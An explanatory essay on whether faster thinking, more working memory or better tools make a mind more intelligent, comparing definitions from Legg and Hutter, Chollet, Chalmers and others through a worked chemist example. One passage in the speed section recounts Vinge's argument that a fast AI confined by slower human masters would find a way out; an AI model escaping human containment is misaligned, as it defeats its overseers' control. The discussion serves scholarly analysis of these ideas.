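# Whether faster thinking, more working memory or better tools make a mind more intelligent

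## Background: the ways a mind could be improved

Cognitive enhancement is any change that lets a mind do more or better intellectual work than it could before. Some changes act on the mind itself, such as a drug that keeps a tired person alert or a faster processor in a machine. Others add something outside it, such as a notebook, a calculator or a well-organised group of colleagues. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists mostly agree that such changes can help a person or a machine accomplish more. They disagree about whether the changes make a mind more intelligent, partly because they disagree about what "more intelligent" means.

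Suppose a chemist is trying to find out why a catalyst stops working after a few hours, and her brain starts to run a thousand times faster. An eight-hour day now gives her 8,000 hours of thought, about four years of full-time work. Her experiments run no faster than before, so a twelve-hour overnight reaction feels to her like 500 days. Suppose instead that she keeps her old speed but gains perfect recall, so she can remember every paper she has read word for word. Or suppose that her mind stays the same but her university buys her a computer powerful enough to simulate the surface of the catalyst atom by atom.

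In each case she will probably solve the problem sooner, and she may solve it where she would otherwise have failed. A colleague who saw only her published papers might well call her more intelligent. Somebody who could follow her thoughts might disagree, at least in the case of speed, if she has the same ideas in the same order and makes the same mistakes. But the fast chemist would score much higher than before on a timed mental test, and psychologists normally treat such scores as evidence of intelligence. The computer is an odder case because she can switch it off and return to her earlier abilities.

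### Working memory, processing speed and g

Working memory is the small amount of information a mind can hold and manipulate at one moment. Anyone who multiplies 38 by 27 without paper runs into its limit, because they tend to forget the first partial result while working out the second. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the human limit at some four or five "chunks", in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A chunk is whatever the mind treats as a single item, so a familiar word is one chunk, while a string of random letters is several. Working memory is separate from long-term memory, so a chemist with perfect recall can still think about only a few facts at once.

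Processing speed is how many elementary steps a mind or machine carries out per unit of time. Engineers can count these steps in a computer, but psychologists have to estimate the speed indirectly in people, usually by timing tasks so easy that almost everybody gets them right, such as matching symbols to digits. In everyday life, the difference shows when two travellers look for the same train on a crowded departures board and one finds it sooner than the other.

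The third term, g, comes from statistics. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. A pupil who is good at French, for example, is more likely than other pupils to be good at mathematics. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and g is the statistical factor used to account for it. Researchers calculate g from the scores of many people, so it describes differences between people, not a part of the brain. Working memory and processing speed both correlate with g. This is a reason to suspect that increasing either would make a person more intelligent, but a correlation across people does not show what would happen if somebody changed one person's speed and nothing else.

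### Amplifying intelligence, from Ashby to Vinge

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) begins with the shortage of very clever people. Testers had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. Ashby thought that searching for a genius to solve society's problems was like the Romans breeding stronger slaves. The steam engine transformed physical work by letting a small effort control a large source of power. Ashby estimated that a modern workman had a thousand horsepower available and about a tenth of one horsepower in his own muscles. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would apply an IQ of a million to a problem. The figure can't be taken literally, because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people.

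Ashby was more exact about what the machine would amplify. He treated problem-solving as selecting a right answer from a set of possible ones. Producing possibilities is easy. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce a given short equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. The hard part is rejecting everything else, and here a small selection can set off a much larger one. Ashby imagined hesitating between two plumbers, Brown and Green, and choosing Green, a selection of one bit of information. His secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, a selection of 15.6 bits (roughly how many times 50,000 must be halved to reach one). Similarly, a designer with modest powers of selection can build a device with greater ones, which can solve problems that the designer cannot.

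In reply to the obvious objection that searching every possibility takes too long, Ashby gave a calculation that separates speed from method. Suppose a problem has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. A device that tested a million combinations every microsecond would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. But if each component can be settled independently of the rest, the search needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby thought that many social and economic problems lay somewhere between these extremes, because parts of an economy often run more or less independently for a while.

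Six years later the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed giving people computers with screens as everyday aids to thought, when hardly anybody had used one that way. He defined augmentation as a mixture of quicker understanding, better understanding and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble, and saw no need to separate these. He at first rejected Ashby's term, because he aimed to match people's existing intelligence to their problems and did not expect to make anybody cleverer. He later accepted it on the condition that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person and her language, methods and tools, while her native intelligence stays the same.

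Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it to show how much tools matter. The writing was slower and less precise, it had to be larger when the writer hurried, and copying a passage twice tired the arm. He then asked how people with brains as good as ours would have developed if this had been the best pencil they could make. He supposed that they would have calculated less and written down fewer long arguments, and that their commerce and government would have developed differently. He demonstrated only that the brick made writing harder, and the rest is conjecture, but the comparison neatly holds the brain fixed while changing the equipment.

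The statistician I. J. Good moved the subject from people to machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". His definition covers only results, so a machine would qualify whether it achieved them through speed, memory or ideas that no human would have. But he did not think fast components would be enough. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he expects computers to reach perhaps a million times the brain's pulse rate, but still thinks an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do a great many things in parallel.

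The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, brought the two lines of thought together. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks together with their users, very close links between one person and a computer, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. This could mean that tools make people more intelligent, or that the tests stop measuring intelligence when candidates can use a computer. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would be something more. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast to suggest how far apart the two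 might be.

In slides for a 2005 talk, Vinge later considered a rule by which the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's speed, bandwidth and memory. Under that rule, every tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so a million-fold improvement adds only six times that amount. Vinge offered the rule as a possible reason the transition he expected might never come, but did not claim that it was true.

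### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) used "intelligence" broadly, to include creativity, social intuition and wisdom. The ways he gave of improving it ranged from infant nutrition and memory drugs to spreadsheets and peer review. His 2014 book of the same title describes three forms that minds improved far beyond the human level could take.

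A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a brain, that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Speed is most useful for work such as a long proof, where each step depends on the one before, because extra helpers can't start on later steps until the earlier ones are finished.

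A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group. It suits problems that break into parts which members can work on at the same time, and it improves with more members or better organisation. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares it with a single fast mind on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. The guide tentatively concludes that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can, at least as well. The best counterexample it offers is that members of a group often know different things and approach a problem differently, although a single fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

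A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better. It is needed for tasks that humans cannot do in practice at all. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals, and the gap between people who have a particular mental capacity and people who lack it. This is the hardest of his forms to define. Ten times the speed or ten times as many members has a clear meaning, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by a number. Bostrom also holds that each form could eventually create the others, so they differ more in what they can do directly than in what they can bring about.

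### What machines could have and brains lack

Biology allows only modest changes of this kind in people, and no treatment will make a chemist think a thousand times faster. Engineers routinely change the speed and memory of computers. In the extract from AI Impacts, Bostrom lists advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones, including the following.

| Property | Human brain | Digital machine |
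|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | Neurons: up to about 200 cycles a second | Processors: about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of internal signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
| Size | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | A warehouse of hardware or more |
| Memory | Four or five chunks in working memory; about a billion bits in long-term memory, on one estimate | Room for far more of both; even a cheap smartphone stores about a hundred times as many bits |
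| Copying | Slow, and each child starts without its parents' knowledge | As many exact copies as the hardware can hold |
| Editing | Difficult to experiment on | Programmers can alter one setting and compare the results |

Some of these differences limit one another. Slow nerve signals limit how large a brain can usefully be. If a signal has to travel between any two points and back within ten milliseconds, a brain can be no more than about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. Slow neurons also limit the kind of computation a brain can do quickly. Bostrom estimates that anything a person does in under a second uses not much more than a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain must rely on doing many steps at once.

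Because of that parallel work, the first row of the table does not measure the speed of thought. A processor's cycle is ten million times shorter than a neuron's, but Bostrom judged in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers. Estimates of that total vary widely. In a survey of the advantages of digital minds, Kaj Sotala cites a likely range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second for running a simulated brain, a ten-million-fold difference.

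Bostrom is more cautious about thinking itself than about hardware, for which he gives figures. He says a larger working memory "might" let a machine grasp at a glance relationships that people can only work through by slow calculation. In the 2009 essay, he had also suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms could matter more than processing power and memory, though they are harder to predict. The advantages he lists correspond fairly directly to his three forms of superintelligence. Fast components favour a speed superintelligence, and copying favours a collective one, since a laboratory with one trained digital chemist could soon have a thousand. Developers who know what to look for can use editing to search for improvements in quality.

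### Three separate questions

The question of whether a faster or better-equipped mind is more intelligent may be about what the word "intelligent" means. A chemist who buys a new computer becomes more intelligent if intelligence is whatever she can achieve with the means she has, but not if it is something about how she thinks, which she keeps when the computer is off. Researchers have proposed exact definitions, some of them mathematical, and the choice among them affects whether she counts as more intelligent.

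Agreeing on what "intelligent" means would not settle what each change does to a mind. Extra speed might bring the chemist ideas she would never have had in an ordinary lifetime, or it might bring her the same ideas sooner, and more working memory may not have the same effect as more speed. Answering this question requires arguments about how thinking works and evidence from animals, from trials of drugs and training, from games and from AI systems.

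What a mind can achieve also depends on the world around it. The chemist's reaction takes twelve hours however fast she thinks, and if her theory allows two explanations, she may have to wait for the result to learn which is right. How often problems require such waiting, and how far a better thinker can avoid it, depend as much on the nature of chemistry, markets or wars as on minds.

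## What "more intelligent" could mean

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter writes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that researchers have defined intelligence in more than seventy ways. Under most of these definitions, an agent is intelligent if it does well at something. They differ on which tasks count, whether the tasks are timed and whether the agent may use equipment. The chemist with the faster brain, the better memory or the new computer therefore becomes more intelligent under some definitions but not others.

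### IQ and g

IQ was originally a ratio: a child's mental age divided by the child's real age, multiplied by 100. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) credits this formula to the psychologist William Stern. A ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Mental age makes little sense for adults, so testers now convert each raw score into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 is higher than about 84 per cent of people's scores, and 130 is higher than about 98 per cent.

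A scale like IQ only ranks people. A score of 140 doesn't mean someone is twice as intelligent as a person who scores 70, just as finishing tenth in a race doesn't mean a runner was twice as fast as the one who finished twentieth. The scale also stops working at very high scores. On the bell curve, fewer than one person in fifty billion would score 200, so testers have nobody to compare such a person with.

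The fast chemist would gain IQ points on timed tests, but only because other people had stayed slow. If everybody's brain sped up equally, everyone would get through more thought in a day and raw scores would rise, but the average IQ would be 100 again as soon as testers recalculated it.

Since g also describes differences between people, it has a similar limit. Many psychologists now use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which places g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from this tradition, with separate entries for short-term memory, processing speed and decision speed. Speed and memory are therefore part of what psychologists measure as intelligence, but tools are not, because the tester normally takes them away.

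It is doubtful whether g means much outside our species. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *The Singularity* (2010) that abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in machines. Legg and Hutter imagine a computer that is only a collection of programs for typical test questions, such as continuing a number series or spotting a pattern in shapes. It might get a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. When a person does well on those questions, we have reason to expect that she could also learn chemistry, but the computer's score gives us no reason to expect that of it.

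Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares g with physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, swimming and sit-ups, their results would correlate, and we could calculate a "physical g". That would not mean a very fit person could do any physical task. No level of fitness would let someone survive on the surface of Venus, for example. Intelligence tests similarly contain only tasks that people can do. Chollet thinks human thought is more specialised than it seems to us. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked them to find the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

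### Scores for machines built from human tests

Some recent proposals apply the psychologists' hierarchy to AI anyway. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It splits this into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each. Four of these are speed, working memory, storing new information in long-term memory, and retrieving it.

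Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for models that are now old, but the scores show that some abilities can improve while others don't. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Working memory rose from 2 points to 4, but speed stayed at 3 out of 10, and both models got zero for storing new memories. The researchers remark that GPT-5 often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

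The test stops at the level of a capable adult, so it can't measure much of what Bostrom meant by a speed superintelligence. A machine a thousand times faster than a person on every speed task would get 10 points, the same as one that only kept up. Hendrycks and colleagues are also strict about tools. They call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses a search engine because it can't reliably recall facts, or relies on a very long context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) because it can't store new memories.

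The equal weights have drawn the most criticism. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on storing memories. Its speed earns it 9 points, the same as it would get for 90 per cent on knowledge. Reynolds argues that a mind which can't retain anything lacks something essential to general intelligence, whereas a slow mind does not. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an ordinary average, so strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the theory determines which abilities to test, but leaves the weights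 and the method of combining the scores to whoever runs the test.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to a person, a fly or a computer program without comparing any of them to a human population. They took ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, and identified their common features. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

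To make this exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any game or problem fits this pattern. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A right guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the agent should always guess one head. If the coins were biased, an intelligent agent would notice after some rounds and change its guess.

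The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment, described by a similar rule for observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
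- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.
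- Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using Occam's razor.

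Memory raises an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence whenever it changes what the agent does. They describe an environment that rewards the agent for switching between "up" and "down" on every turn. A simple learner that reacts only to its latest observation never learns to do this, but one that keeps track of its last two turns does. Planning also helps. On a playground slide, an agent that looks one turn ahead rests at the bottom for a small reward, while one that looks two turns ahead climbs for a bigger one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because chess is only one of infinitely many environments.

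Speed by itself makes no difference to Legg and Hutter's measure. The history contains observations, rewards and actions, but no times, and the environment always waits for the agent's next move. An agent that replies in a microsecond and one that takes a century are the same π if they would give the same replies. However, the measure gives higher scores to agents that learn in few turns, which Legg and Hutter call being "data efficient".

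Legg and Hutter deliberately left time out of their definition of intelligence. Other researchers had included it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as using limited resources, including time, in the best way to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real agent has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. They also argue that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent, and that we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

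The rat example is a good reason not to give extra credit for efficiency. The claim that time limits are superfluous is weaker. It holds for the verbal definition, since real-world goals often come with deadlines. But the formula doesn't measure time, so it doesn't imply any deadlines, and adding them would change the scores.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an earlier design of Hutter's. At every turn, AIXI considers all the environments that fit its history and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It works through every possible future in each environment, then takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if K were known, the remaining computation would take too long to finish. The most intelligent agent on this definition would therefore need unlimited computation for a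 single move. AIXI also gives the scale a maximum score, which may or may not limit real minds.

The most serious objection concerns the weights. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter admit that switching machines can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect little effect on very capable agents if the machine is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their use of Occam's razor altogether. The weights matter because, under the "no free lunch" theorem, any two methods of solving problems do equally well on average if all possible problems count the same. One agent can outscore another only if the weights are unequal, so the ranking is only as sound as the case for preferring simple environments.

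### Chollet's learning efficiency

Chollet's complaint about most tests of AI is that developers can buy skill. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years of practice and beat top human players. It could only play a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and after OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions took a few days to find ways of beating it reliably. A human professional gets good with a few years of practice. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the score is roughly

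skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

averaged over a chosen range of tasks, with more valuable tasks counting for more.

Priors are what the system already knows about the task when it starts, measured as a share of the shortest program that would solve the task. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that handles the practice examples. If that simplest program also handles the real task, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit, however well it performs.

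This measure doesn't include time either. Chollet says that researchers could add the time, computation or energy a system uses, but he leaves them out. If the chemist has to study forty failed catalysts to see what is wrong with them, her score is the same whether that takes her a year or an afternoon. A better memory would raise her score if it let her learn this from fewer catalysts. If one learner takes in what it needs in ten steps and another needs a hundred, Chollet counts all hundred against the second.

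Built-in tools can even count against a system, because they add to its priors. Chollet holds that when an engineer works out how to solve an IQ puzzle and writes the method down as a program, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. He considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

Chollet would probably disagree with Legg and Hutter about whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. Children learn quickly but know little, and they make mistakes that an adult would avoid. The child may score higher on a measure of learning efficiency, but the adult will score higher on a measure of present performance. Chollet does not offer his definition as the only true one. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written partly as a dialogue, doubts that our loose everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency,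 but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

### Intelligence as achievement

Another approach is to measure intelligence by what an agent gets done. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, within your own society. Business people sometimes go further. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as an AI able to make $100 billion in profit. On a definition like this, speed, memory, tools, money and helpful colleagues all count if they contribute to the result.

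Judging intelligence by success is a problem because things can succeed without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter remark that if success meant survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Success can also come from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no", so after a dozen rounds any sensible player says "yes". The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anybody who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

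Legg and Hutter's own measure is also about achieving goals, but it handles luck by averaging over many environments. Wealth is harder to rule out, because it may help in many of them. The computer scientist John McCarthy tried to separate intelligence from other advantages by defining it as the *computational* part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. This excludes the chemist's salary and her strong arms, but it doesn't settle whether her new computer counts, since that also computes. Philosophers still disagree about whether such tools can be part of a mind.

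### One chemist, scored four ways

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. The chemist faces three environments. In the first she looks for patterns in experimental results, and in the second she does long calculations, both with no time limit. In the third a reactor is overheating, and she has one minute to work out which valve to close. Suppose the shortest programs for these environments are one, two and two bits long, which gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

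At her normal speed she needs five minutes for the reactor problem, so she always fails. If her brain runs ten times faster, she needs thirty seconds and usually succeeds. With a calculator and her brain at its normal speed, she gets every calculation right but still solves the reactor problem too late.

| Environment | Weight | Normal speed | Ten times faster | Normal speed with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
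| Patterns, no deadline | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Calculations, no deadline | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Reactor, one minute | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

To measure achievement under a time limit, we multiply each score by its weight and add the results. At normal speed she gets 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. The faster version gets 0.7, and the version with the calculator gets 0.65. A timed mental test wouldn't allow the calculator, so that version would get only 0.5.

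In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the reactor stops heating until she makes her move, so her normal brain gets 0.8 for the third environment as well. Her total becomes 0.7, the same as for the faster version. If we count the calculator as part of the agent, she gets 0.85 with it.

Chollet's measure also needs values for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Suppose hers are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in every environment. The difficulty then equals the sum of her priors and experience, so her score for each task equals her skill once she has learned it, and her total is 0.7 at either speed. The calculator, however, has most of the solution to long calculations already built in. Suppose that, if we again count it as part of her, her priors for that task rise to 0.9 while experience and difficulty both fall to 0.1. Her score for calculations is then 1.0 × 0.1 ÷ 1.0 = 0.1, although she gets every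 answer right, and her total drops to 0.625.

| Definition | Normal speed | Ten times faster | Normal speed with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed test without tools | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Legg and Hutter, no clock | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Chollet, simplified | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.625 |
| Achievement by the clock | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

We can compare the order of the three versions across rows, but not the numbers themselves. The chemist with the calculator is the most intelligent of the three versions by one definition and the least intelligent by another. Extra speed helps her only when she is timed. The order also depends on the weights, even within one definition. If calculations had a weight of 1/2 and patterns 1/4, achievement by the clock would be 0.6 for the faster version and 0.7 for the one with the calculator, reversing their order.

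### Chalmers's way round a definition

Chalmers examined Good's argument that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones. He first assumed that some measure of intelligence exists and stipulated that extra speed alone would not raise it. He then showed that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence".

It needs two capacities, which he calls G and H. G has to be self-amplifying, which means a system with more of it must be proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is any mental capacity that we care about, and it has to rise when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability, because a good programmer may be able to write a program that programs even better. H might be some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have, and nothing stops the process, G will grow enormously and H will rise too.

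Let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can create. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying, starting from us, if our G′ is higher than our G and if, along the chain of systems that follows, G′ always grows by at least the same ratio as G. If we then build a machine with 10 per cent more G than we have, it can build one with at least 10 per cent more again, and after 49 such steps G has grown more than a hundredfold. The link between G and H can be looser. For any level of H we might want, there only has to be some level of G that guarantees it. If that level is a thousand times ours, reaching it will take 73 steps of 10 per cent.

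Either condition may fail. If a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, G levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. G may also grow while H does not. Chalmers finds it more plausible that programming ability would bring scientific ability than that it would bring happiness. He leaves open how strong such connections are, especially for machines.

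We can apply the same method to the chemist. We can ask whether a faster brain would let her explain more catalysts in a year, or harder ones than she can explain now, without deciding whether either counts as intelligence. Hutter calls this method clever and mostly agrees with the analysis, but he complains that it doesn't tell us what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like. He thinks that requires a definition of intelligence.

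### How the scale can create an explosion

Suppose five generations of machines score 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on some measure of intelligence. This looks like an explosion. If we replace each score with its logarithm, which here means counting the zeros, the same machines score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which looks like a steady climb. Both scales put the machines in the same order. Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails.

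Hutter uses chess to show how a change of scale can make diminishing gains look like unbounded growth. Suppose perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and programs improve from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. Their gains shrink as they approach the limit. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and perfect play scores infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.99. He also notes that a tiny advantage can sometimes decide the outcome, as in a race won by a fraction of a second.

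Chalmers admits only measures that fit our intuitions well enough that a machine with a "far greater" score strikes us as far more intelligent. Those intuitions are reasonably firm about order. Most people would put Einstein above an average adult and an average adult above a mouse, but they have no settled view on whether one gap is ten times the other. Switching to the capacities G and H does not solve this, because growth "by at least the same ratio" also depends on the scale. It helps to choose capacities with natural units, such as catalysts explained per year or games won out of a hundred. Explaining twice as many catalysts has a definite meaning, but it describes only the ability to explain catalysts.

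Even people who know that IQ is a rank can slip into treating it as an amount. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that trends like the Flynn effect, the rise of about three IQ points a decade in average scores, would eventually produce superintelligence without AI. In a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answers that three centuries of this rise would add perhaps 90 points, which would not be enough. But an IQ of 190 is a rank of about one in a billion among people today. It doesn't measure how much more such a person could do, so it can't show whether 90 points would be enough.

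### Measuring by human standards

According to Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objects in *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replies that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would matter enormously to us. He adds that if there is a less human-centred measure, the argument may work for that one too.

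The first answer defends Chalmers's argument well, because that argument's conclusion is about what will happen to people. It is less useful for deciding which of two very different minds is more intelligent, because a human-centred measure may miss most of what one of them can do. Chollet gives the example of octopus camouflage, which is complex and highly adaptable, but which people don't see as intelligent because it isn't like anything they do. The second answer depends on somebody finding the less human-centred measure.

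Legg and Hutter believe their measure of intelligence isn't tied to humans, since its formula refers to computation and not to any species. They still have to choose a reference machine, but that choice need not be about humans. Chollet argues that a human frame of reference is necessary, because we can only judge intelligence over some range of tasks, and the tasks that matter to humans are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. The two views conflict when one of the minds is an octopus or a machine, but they hardly conflict when we compare a chemist with a faster copy of herself, because both versions are human and care about the same problems.

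## Speed: whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

The chemist's faster brain is the easiest of the three changes to describe, because her memory and equipment stay the same. Vinge discussed speed while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few of those years. The prisoner needn't be cleverer than the masters, because the prisoner has so much time to think between their moves. Vinge called this weak superhumanity, and it is essentially what Bostrom later called a speed superintelligence.

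Vinge thought that strong superhumanity would take more than speeding up a mind. He imagined a dog's mind running at high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He didn't answer the question, but he clearly expected the answer to be no.

Elsewhere in the same essay, Vinge remarks that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected that machines running such mental trials faster still would bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans. Here he seems to credit speed with the leap that the fast dog fails to make. The two passages are compatible if people can imagine and test possibilities in a way that dogs mostly can't, because extra speed would then help a person a great deal and a dog very little.

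### The fast-thinking dog

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used the dog against people who expect faster computers to lead to runaway machine intelligence. A faster dog, he wrote, is still unlikely to play chess. In *2062*, a later book that Scroll.in excerpted, he added that the dog would have no complex language and would go on dreaming of squirrels and sticks, only more quickly. His reasoning has four steps:

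1. A dog cannot play chess at its normal speed.
2. A faster brain would give the dog the same thoughts in less time.
3. A faster dog therefore could not play chess either.
4. Computers are like the dog in this respect, so speed alone will not make them more intelligent.

Walsh argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a dog might learn to play a decent game if it had thousands of years of training instead of one lifetime. He points out that animals have learned some sign language and simple arithmetic, and that people with learning disabilities have mastered complex skills when teachers gave them longer. He answers the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by citing people who are missing most of their brain but have nearly normal abilities. But those are human brains that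 developed in unusual ways, so they are weak evidence of what a dog's brain could do. Yampolskiy calls Walsh's argument speculation until somebody can test it on an accurately simulated dog, but his own reply is speculation for the same reason.

Yampolskiy's dog also differs from Walsh's in how much training it gets. Suppose a dog's brain runs a thousand times faster for ten years while its trainer stays at normal speed. The dog gets 10,000 years of thought but only ten years of lessons. To give it 10,000 years of lessons, we would have to speed up the trainer too.

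The dog would have the same thoughts in less time if everything around it sped up along with its brain. If only its brain sped up, it would have far more time to think between one event and the next, so its thoughts would be different, though they might still be about the same things.

Yampolskiy's second comparison is with the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but, he says, could do so if sped up. The extra speed lets it keep up with the speaker, but a slow processor with the right program and enough memory could also transcribe a recording, perhaps over several days. Nobody has shown that the dog has a chess program that is merely running too slowly.

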